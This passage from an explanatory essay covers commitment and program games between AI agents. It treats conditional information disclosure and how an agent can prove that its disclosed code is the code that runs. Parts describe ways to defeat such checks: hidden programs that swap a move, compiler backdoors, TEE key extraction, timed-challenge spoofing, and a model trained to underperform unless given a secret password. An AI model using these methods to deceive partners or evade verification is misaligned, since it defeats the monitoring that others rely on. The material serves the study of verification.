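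A yes-or-no signal is enough in principle. Oesterheld and his colleagues prove a counterpart to Tennenholtz's theorem, which shows that with a suitable signal, the players can reach any outcome that gives each of them more than the other could hold them to. The signal is 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. The programs carry out the agreement on 0 and punish on 1. They work like CliqueBot, except that a go-between compares the code.

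More natural measures of how much two programs differ also tend to make cooperation fair. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets three conditions. It must treat the players alike, be lowest for exact copies and reveal little about very different programs. A player getting less than its partner could then do better by submitting a copy of the partner's program, which rules out lopsided agreements like the one in the first section.

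A single number can still reveal a lot. If a go-between compares the complete programs and reports no difference, each player learns that the other's capitulation threshold is the same as its own. Comparing only how the programs decide the present game is safer, but an exploiter can still use the reported difference to measure the other player's limit. In the example without noise, a player who submits a limit of 0 observes a difference equal to the other player's limit. Noise makes one such measurement unreliable, but a player who can repeat it many times can average the noise away.

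The number is also easier for neural networks to use than code. A network that reads another's weights needs an input at least as large as the other network, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Oesterheld and his colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5. In all 26 runs without preparation, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then prepared each network by training it to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. After this preparation, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

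### When the partner needs a private fact

A similarity score helps if the partner only needs to know how the agent will act. But in many negotiations, the two sides fail to agree because one has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with a dispute between two countries, adapted from earlier work on the causes of war.

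Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory worth 1. If Country 2 refuses, they fight for the whole territory. Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and that Country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong.

A strong Country 2 expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.5. A weak one accepts 0.1. Country 1 can therefore offer 0.5 and be sure of keeping the other 0.5. If it offers 0.1 instead, it keeps 0.9 when Country 2 is weak, and otherwise gets a war worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. That averages

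0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54,

so Country 1 makes the low offer. If Country 2 is strong, they go to war and waste 0.2 between them.

Country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also see a weak point, which Country 1 currently knows only to be in one of two places. Country 1 gains 0.1 by striking the correct place and loses 0.2 by striking the wrong one. As long as it has to guess, the expected value of a strike is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05, so it doesn't strike. After an inspection, it would know which place to strike and would be certain to gain 0.1.

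A strong Country 2 that admitted the inspectors would therefore receive an offer of 0.5, accept it and then suffer a strike. If the strike does 0.3 of damage, Country 2 gets 0.2, whereas war would give it 0.5. It would refuse the inspectors even if the damage were tiny, because the offer is worth no more to it than fighting. A weak Country 2 also refuses them, so Country 1 learns nothing from a refusal, and the unravelling that would normally force strong types to disclose doesn't occur.

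Country 2 would have no difficulty if it could show its strength and hide its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in an earlier version of the work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), that unravelling would then reveal whether its army was strong. They suggest that AI agents could be in the same position as Country 2 if they have to share all the weights of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts.

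### Disclosing only to programs that meet a condition

Conditional disclosure means revealing private information only to partners whose programs meet a stated condition. Suppose each country submits a program, and the programs can read each other before either country discloses anything. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if Country 1's program commits to offering a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning a war, and to not striking the weak point.

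| Average payoff | No inspection | Inspection without conditions | Inspection on these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country 2, if strong** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Country 2, if weak** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Country 1** | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Country 1 would prefer to inspect without conditions, but Country 2 would never allow it. Conditional inspection avoids war and leaves Country 2 better off than no inspection would, whether Country 2 is strong or weak. Country 1 also does better on average, although it keeps only 0.8 instead of 0.9 if Country 2 is weak.

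A weak Country 2 would do better still if it could pass for a strong one, getting 0.6 instead of 0.2. So the agreement would collapse if Country 2 only had to state its strength. Forges (2013) proved an earlier theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's information. That theorem covers only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this restriction because the inspectors see Country 2's actual strength.

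Their folk theorem generalises the example. Each player submits a program that examines the other programs, decides which players to disclose its private information to, and chooses an action. The theorem describes the average payoffs that the players can reach in equilibrium. These are exactly the payoffs that satisfy two requirements:

- The players could reach them by coordinating their actions if everybody's private information were known to all.
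- Each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it as harshly as they could while hiding their own information from it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach any such payoffs by giving each player a program that recognises the others' agreed programs. If all the programs are the agreed ones, they disclose everything to each other and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different program, the others share information among themselves but disclose nothing to that player and punish it. The second requirement means that the player can't expect to gain by doing this. With only two players, the one who kept to the agreement discloses nothing and punishes the other.

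The punishment may fail if the punisher has already disclosed its secret. Suppose that Country 1's program doesn't rule out a strike, so Country 2's program rejects every offer and fights. Country 1 then gets 0.3 from a war against a strong opponent and 0.7 against a weak one, an average of 0.46, compared with 0.56 under the agreement. If Country 1 already knew Country 2's weak point, it could strike there and raise its average by 0.1 to 0.56, so the punishment wouldn't deter it. In a design that Peters and Szentes published in 2012, programs disclose unconditionally, which leaves the punisher exploitable and makes fewer outcomes possible.

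Conditional disclosure can help even when there is no weak point to protect. The earlier version by DiGiovanni and Clifton describes an auction in which two firms both pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the goods. The goods are worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to each firm, known only to that firm. There is an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses its value and a firm with value *v* bids *v*²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 wins 80% of the time and pays 0.32 either way, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms can compare their values and agree that the one with the lower value bids nothing and the other bids a token amount. The firm with a value of 0.8 then expects almost 0.64. Its gain comes at the expense of whoever collects the bids, so cooperation like this isn't necessarily good for outsiders.

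### Avoiding circular conditions

Two programs that each disclose only if the other does can wait for each other forever. The programs in the theorem avoid this by checking each other's identity instead of each other's decisions. They therefore share CliqueBot's weakness of punishing even programs that would have made the same decisions.

To remove this weakness, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a program by Oesterheld that simulates the other player and copies its move, but sometimes cooperates without simulating. Their program simulates the other programs to check whether they disclose their private information and follow the plan, and normally does the same only if they do. At each level of simulation, it also has a small probability ε of disclosing without checking. Similar exceptions let it carry out the plan without simulating further, but only once it knows the others' private information.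 For example, Country 1 can't offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning until it has seen how strong Country 2 is.

All the programs use the same random numbers, so they make these exceptions together and the simulations end. They have no access to how many levels of simulation they are in, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

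A player who submits a different program can gain at most

[1/(1 − ε)² − 1] × the highest payoff in the game.

This is about 2% of the highest payoff when ε is 1%, and about 11% when ε is 5%. A smaller ε is safer but slower, because the simulations are certain to end only when the random numbers trigger exceptions at two levels in a row. That takes about 10,000 levels on average if ε is 1% and about 420 if it is 5%, compared with 100 and 20 for Oesterheld's original program.

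The formula counts only payoffs in the current game, so it understates the harm the exceptions can do. With ε at 1%, someone who deals with 100 such programs and intends to cheat them all can still expect to learn roughly one secret. If that secret is the location of a weak point, it remains valuable after the game ends.

### What conditional disclosure takes for granted

The theorem assumes that a player can withhold information but cannot disclose anything false. Inspectors can count tanks, but the highest price a buyer would pay is harder to verify unless someone can read it in the program that makes the buyer's decisions.

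The players must also be able to read each other's conditions before they release any secrets. If the conditions and the secrets are in the same source code, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, an agent that shares its code may reveal its private information at once and get nothing in return. They suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent can publish the module containing its strategy and withhold the one containing its private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the programs had decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. Cryptographic methods might serve the same purpose.

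The conditions a party sets for disclosure can themselves reveal information. A country that admits inspectors only if the other side promises not to strike has confirmed that it has a weak point worth striking. It can avoid this by demanding the same promise even when it has no weak point, if doing so does it little harm.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different agents may make commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton partly agree. They doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated, and they present their framework as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time.

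Finally, a condition protects a secret only for as long as the partner's commitment lasts. Country 1's program commits it not to strike during this dispute, but next year its inspectors will still know where the weak point is. A strong Country 2 gains 0.1 from the agreement, getting 0.6 instead of 0.5, but would lose 0.3 from a later strike. If Country 2 can't move the weak point or obtain a longer commitment, it should admit the inspectors only if it thinks the chance of a later strike is below one third.

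## Proving that the disclosed code is the code that runs

DupocBot's guarantee holds only if the program it has read is the one it plays against, so an agent that discloses its code also has to show that this code will choose the agent's move.

### Four claims

An owner who hands a partner a file and asks it to rely on the contents is making four claims:

1. The code exists. The file contains a complete program that the partner can read and run.
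2. The code runs now, on the machine that will choose the owner's move.
3. Nothing else runs beside it that could change or replace its move.
4. The code will still run later, when the move is due.

Suppose the owner sends its partner a copy of DupocBot, and both sides will move at noon. Anyone can copy DupocBot, so the owner can easily show that the code exists. It can then leave the file on a disk and run a program that always defects. It can also run DupocBot but pass the output through a second program that changes every C to a D. Or it can run DupocBot alone all morning, let the partner inspect the machine at 11:00, and install the defecting program at 11:55. In each case, the partner cooperates because it has read a cooperative program, and the owner gets 3.

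The partner doesn't need to be certain that the disclosed code is genuine. Cooperating earns it 2 if the disclosed code chooses the move and −1 if a defecting program does, so it should cooperate if the probability that the code is genuine is above one third. An inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating either. If it catches a cheat before the move with probability *d*, and the partner then defects, cheating earns the owner 3(1 − *d*) on average, while honesty earns 2. Cheating is the worse choice if *d* is above one third, so inspectors can deter an owner who is cleverer than they are.

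Inspection has to be much more reliable when the stakes are higher. If a successful betrayal is worth 1,000 instead of 3, and honesty is still worth 2, the inspection has to catch more than 99.8% of cheats.

### Watching the machine

A partner could try to check which program the owner's machine runs by inspecting the hardware. Its engineers could attach instruments to the processor, record the contents of the memory, reconstruct the program and compare it with the disclosed file. This might work for a single simple computer, but a large AI system may run on thousands of chips, and the owner decides which ones the engineers get to see. The partner would also obtain everything else in the recorded memory, such as the owner's maximum price.

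Watching behaviour is less intrusive. A partner that has the code can run its own copy and compare the output with what the owner does. But even many correct predictions only show that the two programs have behaved alike so far. An owner can imitate DupocBot for years and then defect in the first deal where defecting is worth it, and the partner can't detect this beforehand by watching behaviour.

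The owner could also keep logs, which the partner may check at any time against the disclosed code and the owner's visible behaviour. An owner might rewrite the logs before an inspection, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains how cryptographic commitments prevent this. The owner's machine puts each log entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same string. The machine sends the string to the partner immediately and keeps the entry private. If the owner later reveals the entry, the partner can recompute the string to check whether the entry has changed.

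The partner can check a large log by opening a random sample of its entries. If the owner has falsified 1% of 10,000 entries and the partner opens 300, the chance of missing every false entry is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the owner has falsified only the entry that records the betrayal, a sample of 300 has just a 3% chance of including it. The partner should therefore always open the entry for the move that matters.

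Commitments prevent later changes, but an owner could feed false entries to the hash function from the start. The partner therefore has to trust the device that makes the commitments. Harack and colleagues suggest placing it in the network equipment, where both sides can inspect it, or having each side and a third party supply a device, with an alarm if the three devices disagree.

### From readable text to a running program

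A compiler translates DupocBot's source code into machine instructions, which the processor then executes. The partner reads the source code and needs to know that the instructions being executed came from it.

Reproducible builds link the disclosed source code to a specific executable file. The owner publishes the code with exact instructions for compiling it, including the compiler version and all settings, so that everyone who follows them gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The partner compiles the code on its own computer and computes the hash of the result. If it can later find out the hash of the file loaded on the owner's machine, it only has to compare the two hashes.

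The partner now has to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture why reading the compiler's own source code doesn't settle the matter. His attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords when people log in, and adds a secret password to the translation.
2. Change it so that it also recognises its own source code, and adds both changes to the translation.
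3. Compile this altered compiler once, then restore its source code to the original.

The compiler's source code is now clean, but anybody who compiles it with the existing compiler gets another infected compiler. An infected compiler could likewise recognise DupocBot's source code and produce a program that always defects. If the partner used the same compiler, it would get the same file as the owner, and the hashes would match.

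A second, independently written compiler can expose the attack. David A. Wheeler's method is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler, and then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final result is identical to what the suspect compiler produces from that source code. If it is infected, the two differ because only the suspect compiler's output contains the extra instructions. The partner then only has to trust that nobody has planted the same attack in both compilers.

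The weights of a neural network need no compiler, so the partner can hash them directly. But the partner can know exactly which weights the owner uses without knowing how the model will behave. Harack and colleagues describe a developer whose training code makes a model perform badly unless the query contains a secret password. The model would seem weak in any test that didn't include the password, and its weights would still match the declared hash, because the developer declared that same model.

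### A signature from the chip

The partner still has to learn which file the owner's machine has loaded. Remote attestation is a signed statement about this from the hardware. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts this part's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has, and detects attempts to tamper with it. A typical attestation goes as follows:

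1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the public key that goes with it.
2. When the chip loads a program into the isolated area, it computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. The partner sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with the measurement, so the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The partner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the file it compiled itself.

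*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes that researchers package their code, run it in an isolated area and collect the signed report as evidence of what they ran. Large AI models also need graphics chips, so the partner gets one report from the main processor and another from the graphics chip. The graphics chip releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the chain of signatures has been verified.

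The measurement covers the software at launch. If the program can download new instructions afterwards, it may behave differently while the measurement stays the same, so the partner should check the code for this feature. The owner could also run DupocBot in the isolated area and let another machine send the actual move. To prevent this, the program can create its own signing key inside the area and have the chip include the matching public key in its report. The partner then accepts only moves signed with that key.

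All this depends on the manufacturer and on the secrecy of the chip's key, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, which defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker must control the operating system's kernel and place a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot. The attack then takes three minutes.

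TEE.fail exploits the fact that Intel's and AMD's chips always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same encrypted text. Somebody who records the memory traffic can therefore recognise repetitions and work out secret keys. With a stolen attestation key, the researchers could run AI workloads outside the isolated area and still pass Nvidia's check. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

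Other attacks need different kinds of access. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists BadRAM (2025) and Battering RAM (2026), which both make two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses only software. On AMD's first generation of processors with this protection, someone who can run code on outdated firmware can extract the secret seed behind the chip's signing keys. A signed report that the firmware is up to date is therefore no evidence that the chip is safe.

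These attacks matter more between two agents than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly fears that an intruder or the company renting out the machine will spy on its program, but the company would risk its business by fitting devices to its customers' memory chips. In a program game, the possible cheat is the machine's owner, who may keep it in its own building, control the operating system and have months to work on the hardware, when three minutes alone with the machine can be enough.

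A stolen key can also be reused. Suppose the owner gives up 1,000 units of payoff to obtain it. Betraying an honest partner earns 3 instead of 2, so the theft isn't worthwhile for a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But the key can sign false reports about any program to any number of partners, so the owner breaks even after 1,000 betrayals, unless partners find out first.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges that confidential computing (running programs in such isolated areas) is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial AI models. He would not rely on it if a state with the skills of the United States or China tried hard to break it. This seems about right for agents too, since a cheat will spend more when the deal is worth more. Harack and colleagues recommend physically monitoring the chips from manufacture to use, which would make it harder to fit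 a device like the one in TEE.fail but wouldn't stop an attack that uses only software.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Almost any claim that someone makes with a computer depends on all the hardware and software underneath it. Harack and colleagues name some cryptographic proofs as the major exception, because the recipient can check them while trusting only its own computer.

In a simplified proof of execution, the owner first commits to the program by publishing its hash, then runs the program and records every intermediate value. The owner encodes the claim that each value follows from the ones before it as a large set of equations, in such a way that a single false step makes most of them fail. A hash function picks a few of these equations in a way the owner can't control, and the owner sends the values that appear in them. If these equations hold, the partner can be practically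 certain that every step was correct, although it has checked only a tiny part of the calculation.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program. A neural network with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it writes, so a 500-word answer takes about 100 trillion. A chip that does a thousand trillion operations a second could finish that in a tenth of a second. If the proof multiplied the work by 10,000, the same chip would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That would be tolerable for one important treaty but far too slow for an agent that makes thousands of small deals a day.

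An agent can avoid most of the overhead by letting a small program make the final decision. DupocBot is especially convenient because when it cooperates, it has found a proof that the partner cooperates. The owner can send this proof to the partner, who checks it line by line and then knows that DupocBot's code returns C, without anyone having to prove anything about the search. When DupocBot defects, the owner would have to show that the whole search failed.

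But a proof that DupocBot returns C doesn't show that the owner will play C. The owner can run DupocBot, send a valid proof of the result and then defect. Harack and colleagues similarly note that verifiable computing can prove that a computation took place, but can't prove that no other computation did.

The two sides can close this gap if they control what counts as a move. Suppose that cooperating means paying money into a joint project. Each side deposits its contribution with a bank, and the bank carries out a payment order only if it comes with a proof that the agreed program issued it. The bank will ignore any orders from a defecting program on the owner's machine. The bank does the job of the shared computer in Tennenholtz's program game, but it only has to check proofs instead of running both programs. However, the partner now has to trust the bank, and the method works only for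 moves that a third party can carry out or block, so a bank couldn't use it to stop an army from crossing a border.

### Ruling out hidden computation

If nobody can block the move, the partner has to know that no other program can make it. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence of many kinds to show that it lacks one.

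A partner can put a limit on hidden computation by accounting for a limited resource, such as chip time. If the partner knows a data centre contains 10,000 chips and can account for 99% of their working time, at most 1% is left for anything hidden. The owner might have secret chips elsewhere, but money spent on declared chips isn't available for secret ones.

Counting chips limits how much computation a hidden program can do. An owner with little spare computing power can't secretly train a large model or run millions of offline simulations of its partner. But a hidden program that only switches a move from C to D needs almost no computing power. Counting chips is therefore better suited to a treaty on training AI models than to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

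A timed challenge is meant to detect even a small substitution. The partner sends a random number. The owner's program must use it to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and return a checksum, a number that depends on everything read. Suppose an honest machine needs 10 seconds. A machine that holds a different program must keep a copy of the disclosed program elsewhere and redirect each read to it, which might raise the time to 11 seconds. The partner accepts only answers that arrive within 10.5 seconds.

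The test depends on the partner's knowledge of the machine. If the owner has secretly installed a processor that is 10% faster, the dishonest answer takes 10 seconds and passes. The owner can also forward the challenge to a second machine that runs the honest program, which adds only a fraction of a second. And the answer reflects the memory only during those 10 seconds, so the partner can't use it to determine what the machine will contain at noon.

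The partner could instead demand that the owner use up its spare computing power. Suppose the machine can do 100 units of work an hour and the disclosed program takes 60. The partner sets puzzles that take the other 40 units, such as finding a number whose hash begins with 40 zeros in binary. Finding one takes about a trillion attempts on average, but the partner can check the answer with one calculation.

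An owner can fake this as well. It may have found a faster way to run the disclosed program, which now takes 40 units and leaves 20 free. Or it may solve the puzzles on cheap chips built for computing hashes, leaving its main processors idle. An honest owner, meanwhile, has no computing power left to respond to an attack. It would probably accept such terms only for a short time, during an important negotiation, or from a much stronger party that also protects it. Even then, a program that only flips the move needs so little computing power that no realistic set of puzzles would prevent it from running.

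The remaining option is physical inspection. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect a data centre together, seal the equipment and monitor the doors. All traffic in and out then passes through a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross without the inspecting side noticing. This addresses the program behind DupocBot directly, because the partner can see whether the message that leaves the building is the one DupocBot sent.

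Monitoring traffic at the perimeter can miss hidden information, because an owner could encode it in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise, such as timestamps. Checking the chips is even harder. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't verify another. Only much simpler chips can be fully checked, so Harack and colleagues would build the monitoring equipment from those. This is possible because the equipment doesn't have to be as fast as the AI hardware it monitors.

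Two imperfect checks used together can catch cheating that one of them would miss. In an example by Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the checks are independent, the cheat gets past both 1% of the time. With honesty worth 2, this deters any betrayal worth less than 200, since 1% of 200 is 2. But two checks that rely on signatures from the same chip aren't independent, because one stolen key defeats both.

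### Keeping the code in place

An owner can pass every one of these tests and then change the program. Checks at random times help only if the owner can't tell when the decisive move will come. Otherwise, the owner can run the disclosed program until just before that move and then switch to another.

Continuous contact is better. Harack and colleagues discuss data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors from both sides would examine once. The owner could then move the container to a secret location while devices inside keep reporting that nobody has opened it. If the reports stop for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner has to bring the container back for a new inspection. The partner learns of a broken seal quickly, although perhaps not quickly enough if the owner breaks it a minute before attacking.

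In the bank example, the program stays in place because the owner no longer controls the money and can't get it back by changing its own software. An agent that handed over everything it owns would make this arrangement permanent.

### Building a new agent together

Tim Freeman proposed a procedure based on this idea, and Wei Dai worked it out further in 2009. Instead of examining each other's existing machines, two agents take part in a joint construction. It has two forms. In one, each agent builds a new copy of itself from scratch while the other watches. In the other, they build a single successor that acts for both:

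1. The agents bargain until they agree on a decision algorithm.
2. They build a new agent that runs it, and each monitors the construction.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new agent.
4. The old agents shut down.

The dangerous moment comes when one agent has transferred its resources and the other hasn't. If the successor always cooperates, agent A may transfer everything while agent B holds back and defects, so that A gets −1 and B gets 3. The safeguard is to write the successor so that it cooperates only if both have transferred. If only A has, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and if only B has, it acts as B would have. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents without proof of each other's code would both defect, which gives these payoffs:

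| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps its resources** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can lose by transferring, and each gains 2 if the other does too. They can even transfer one after the other.

Dai also gave a simple formal version. Each player sends the text of a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different text it receives. The players then decide whether to transfer their resources to the machine built from their text. In equilibrium, they all send the same text and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone did so and defects otherwise. Like CliqueBot, this relies on identical texts, but that is less of a weakness here because the players have to negotiate over the program anyway.

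Joint construction has an advantage over inspecting a finished machine, which its owner may have spent years preparing to deceive inspectors. On neutral ground, neither agent has had time alone with the equipment. Harack and colleagues describe the same benefit for hardware that two states both need to trust. If either state tested the device in its own laboratory, the other would fear that it had been altered. Testing the device together in a facility that both states control avoids this problem.

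The most serious objection is that the agents still have to trust the builders and the transfer. Dai assumes the construction service, but real agents would have to check its tools, compiler and chips. They could use chips simple enough to inspect, or manufacture them jointly, but then the successor might be slower than either agent it replaces.

The transfer again requires each agent to prove that something doesn't exist, in this case resources it has held back. Suppose B owns 100 units of resources and transfers 80. If the successor can't detect the missing 20, it treats the transfer as complete and cooperates. B, or a secret copy that didn't shut down, can then use the 20 against it. The safeguard in the successor's code works only if the successor can identify everything each agent owns. This may be feasible for land, satellites or registered shares, which are hard to hide, but it is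 much less feasible for computing power or copies of a program.

Joint construction is also harder when the agents' resources are far apart, because they may need a copy of the successor in each place, and someone then has to make sure that the copies stay the same. Joint construction enforces a bargain but doesn't help the agents reach one. They could spend years arguing over the successor's goals, or agree on terms that one of them later finds to be a mistake.

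People already do something similar on a smaller scale. Two companies that don't trust each other can set up a joint venture with its own statutes, staff and bank account, and each can check what the other has paid in. They keep most of their assets outside the venture, so they also rely on courts. An agent that transferred everything would not need a court, but it could not reverse the transfer.

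### Whether better proof exposes more

bryjnar treats the question of whether the code is genuine as separate from the danger of disclosing it. As questions, the two are separate. One is about how a partner could use a true description of the agent, and the other is about how it could know that the description is true. In practice, an agent that answers one of them often changes the answer to the other.

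The easiest way to prove completely which code runs is to let the partner run the agent on the partner's own computer. The partner then knows exactly which program is running and can make sure that nothing else runs. But it also has a complete copy of the agent, which it can simulate offline.

With other methods, closer measurement tends to provide better evidence but also expose more information. Readings of a graphics chip's power consumption, for example, can help show that it is doing only what its owner declared. But Harack and colleagues note that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data the chip is processing, even when the data is in an isolated area. Totals over longer periods don't carry the same danger, but they give only a rough idea of what the chip did.

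Even data that seems harmless can reveal a secret. The containers that report from hidden places carry motion sensors or microphones to detect break-ins. An opponent could set off a small earthquake and calculate each container's location from the exact time its sensors react. Harack and colleagues suggest using less precise sensors, but these would also be worse at detecting break-ins. States have refused inspections for similar reasons. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus protected his regime.

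Some verification measures pose little security risk. Seals on a cabinet and cameras on a door reveal almost nothing about the program inside, and Harack and colleagues expect most measures of this kind not to affect the owner's security. Committing to a log entry is similarly safe until the owner reveals the entry. An agent should use such measures first and accept closer inspection only for what they can't verify.

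How much an agent exposes through joint construction varies greatly with the form it takes. An agent that rebuilds itself while the other watches shows its whole source code. If the two agents build a single successor instead, it can be a new program that contains neither agent's old code, so it reveals only what they have agreed. But the safeguard against a failed transfer requires the successor to act as A would have acted alone if B doesn't transfer its resources, so A has to put its own decision algorithm into a program that B inspects. A could instead have the successor return A's resources if B doesn't transfer. Then A must stay in existence until the transfer is complete, and B must be able to check that A shuts down afterwards.

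Proof also reduces the exploiter's risk. In the earlier example, a threatener spends 5 to threaten an agent whose code shows a capitulation threshold of 100, and collects 10. Suppose the code is genuine with probability *g*, and that otherwise the agent refuses. The threatener's expected profit is 10*g* − 5, so it makes the threat only if *g* is above one half. A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs a probability of only one third to cooperate. If both believe *g* is 40%, the partner expects 0.2 from cooperating and cooperates, while the threatener expects to lose 1 and makes no threat.

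With other payoffs, the order could be reversed, and an exploiter that loses nothing by attacking doesn't need to be sure the attack will work. But the example shows that an agent may be better off with moderate evidence for its code than with perfect evidence. If the same code contains both behaviours, anything that convinces the partner that the agent will cooperate also convinces a threatener that it will give in.

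An agent that can prove which code it runs can also prove that it is committed to an unfair demand. This tactic works if the other agent can't avoid receiving the proof. Better methods of proof therefore raise the reward for committing first. They also give agents a reason to refuse to look at each other's code, which would end any cooperation that depends on reading it.

An attestation report can avoid some of these dangers because it contains only the hash of a program. A partner who receives the same hash every day knows that the program hasn't changed, but learns nothing it could exploit. The partner still can't know whether the program cooperates unless someone or something it trusts has examined the code.

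## Letting a partner check the code without handing it over

An agent that wants to prove it will cooperate without revealing anything else faces a problem that also comes up in law. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti et al., 2022) calls this a verification dilemma, in which someone can prove a fact only by revealing much more, and so must either reveal too much or lose the opportunity. One of its examples is TargetSmart, a data firm that advises Democratic campaigns in the United States. An investment firm said it might fund a partnership, and TargetSmart let it see source code, client information and contracts under a non-disclosure agreement. According to the lawsuit TargetSmart later filed, the investment firm represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and passed the material on.

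A non-disclosure agreement only lets the owner claim damages after a leak, and it can't make the partner forget the code. Two agents outside the reach of any court can't even claim damages, so they need a way to check each other's code without reading it.

### Testing encrypted code

bryjnar's protocol for this uses homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on data without being able to read it. A toy scheme shows how this works for addition. Suppose agent A wants its partner B to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. A adds a secret random number to each, say 5,000 to the first and 8,000 to the second, and sends B 5,012 and 8,030. B returns the sum, 13,042. A subtracts 13,000 and gets 42. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply, which is enough to run any program with a fixed number of steps.

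The protocol has four steps:

1. A encrypts its source code with a key that only A has, and sends the result to B.
2. B runs a program called the validator on the encrypted code. The validator outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't, and signs this verdict with B's secret signing key. All of this happens under A's encryption, so B can't read the result. B sends it to A.
3. A decrypts the result and checks that it contains only a 0 or a 1 and a signature. If so, A sends the decrypted verdict back to B.
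4. B checks that the signature is its own.

The signature stops A from decrypting a 0 and reporting a 1. A never sees B's signing key, provided the encryption scheme also hides B's calculation from A. B should announce a fresh random number before each run and have the validator sign it along with the verdict. Otherwise, A could send back a signed 1 from an earlier run.

If both sides follow the rules, each learns only the verdict. But A has to make sure the signature doesn't leak anything more. If B's signature scheme allows 1,024 (2¹⁰) valid signatures for the same verdict, the validator can leak ten more bits by choosing one based on what it finds in the code. Using a scheme with only one valid signature for each message prevents this.

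### Which question did B ask?

B still has the encrypted code when the protocol ends. A reader of bryjnar's post worried that B could run a second program on it to work out whether A would give in to a certain threat, then compare the encrypted answer with the encrypted 1 from the first run. bryjnar replied that this shouldn't work, because good encryption mixes in random numbers, which make two encryptions of the same bit look different.

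But bryjnar conceded that B doesn't need this trick. A can check only the form of the answer, so B can run any program that outputs a 0 or a 1, and A will decrypt the result for it. B may be testing whether A can be blackmailed while A thinks B is testing whether A is trustworthy.

B can profit from even one dishonest question. In the earlier example, every threat lost money because A's capitulation threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere up to 1,000. B can now ask whether the threshold is at most 100. One time in ten the answer is yes, and B threatens 100, spends 5 and collects 10. Otherwise B does nothing, so it gains 0.5 on average.

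With more runs, B can find the threshold exactly. If it is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, B can halve the range with each run, as in the search for a buyer's maximum price. After ten runs, only one of the 1,024 values is left. A could allow each partner only one run, but ten partners could pool their answers. They could ask at the same time, each for a different binary digit of the threshold.

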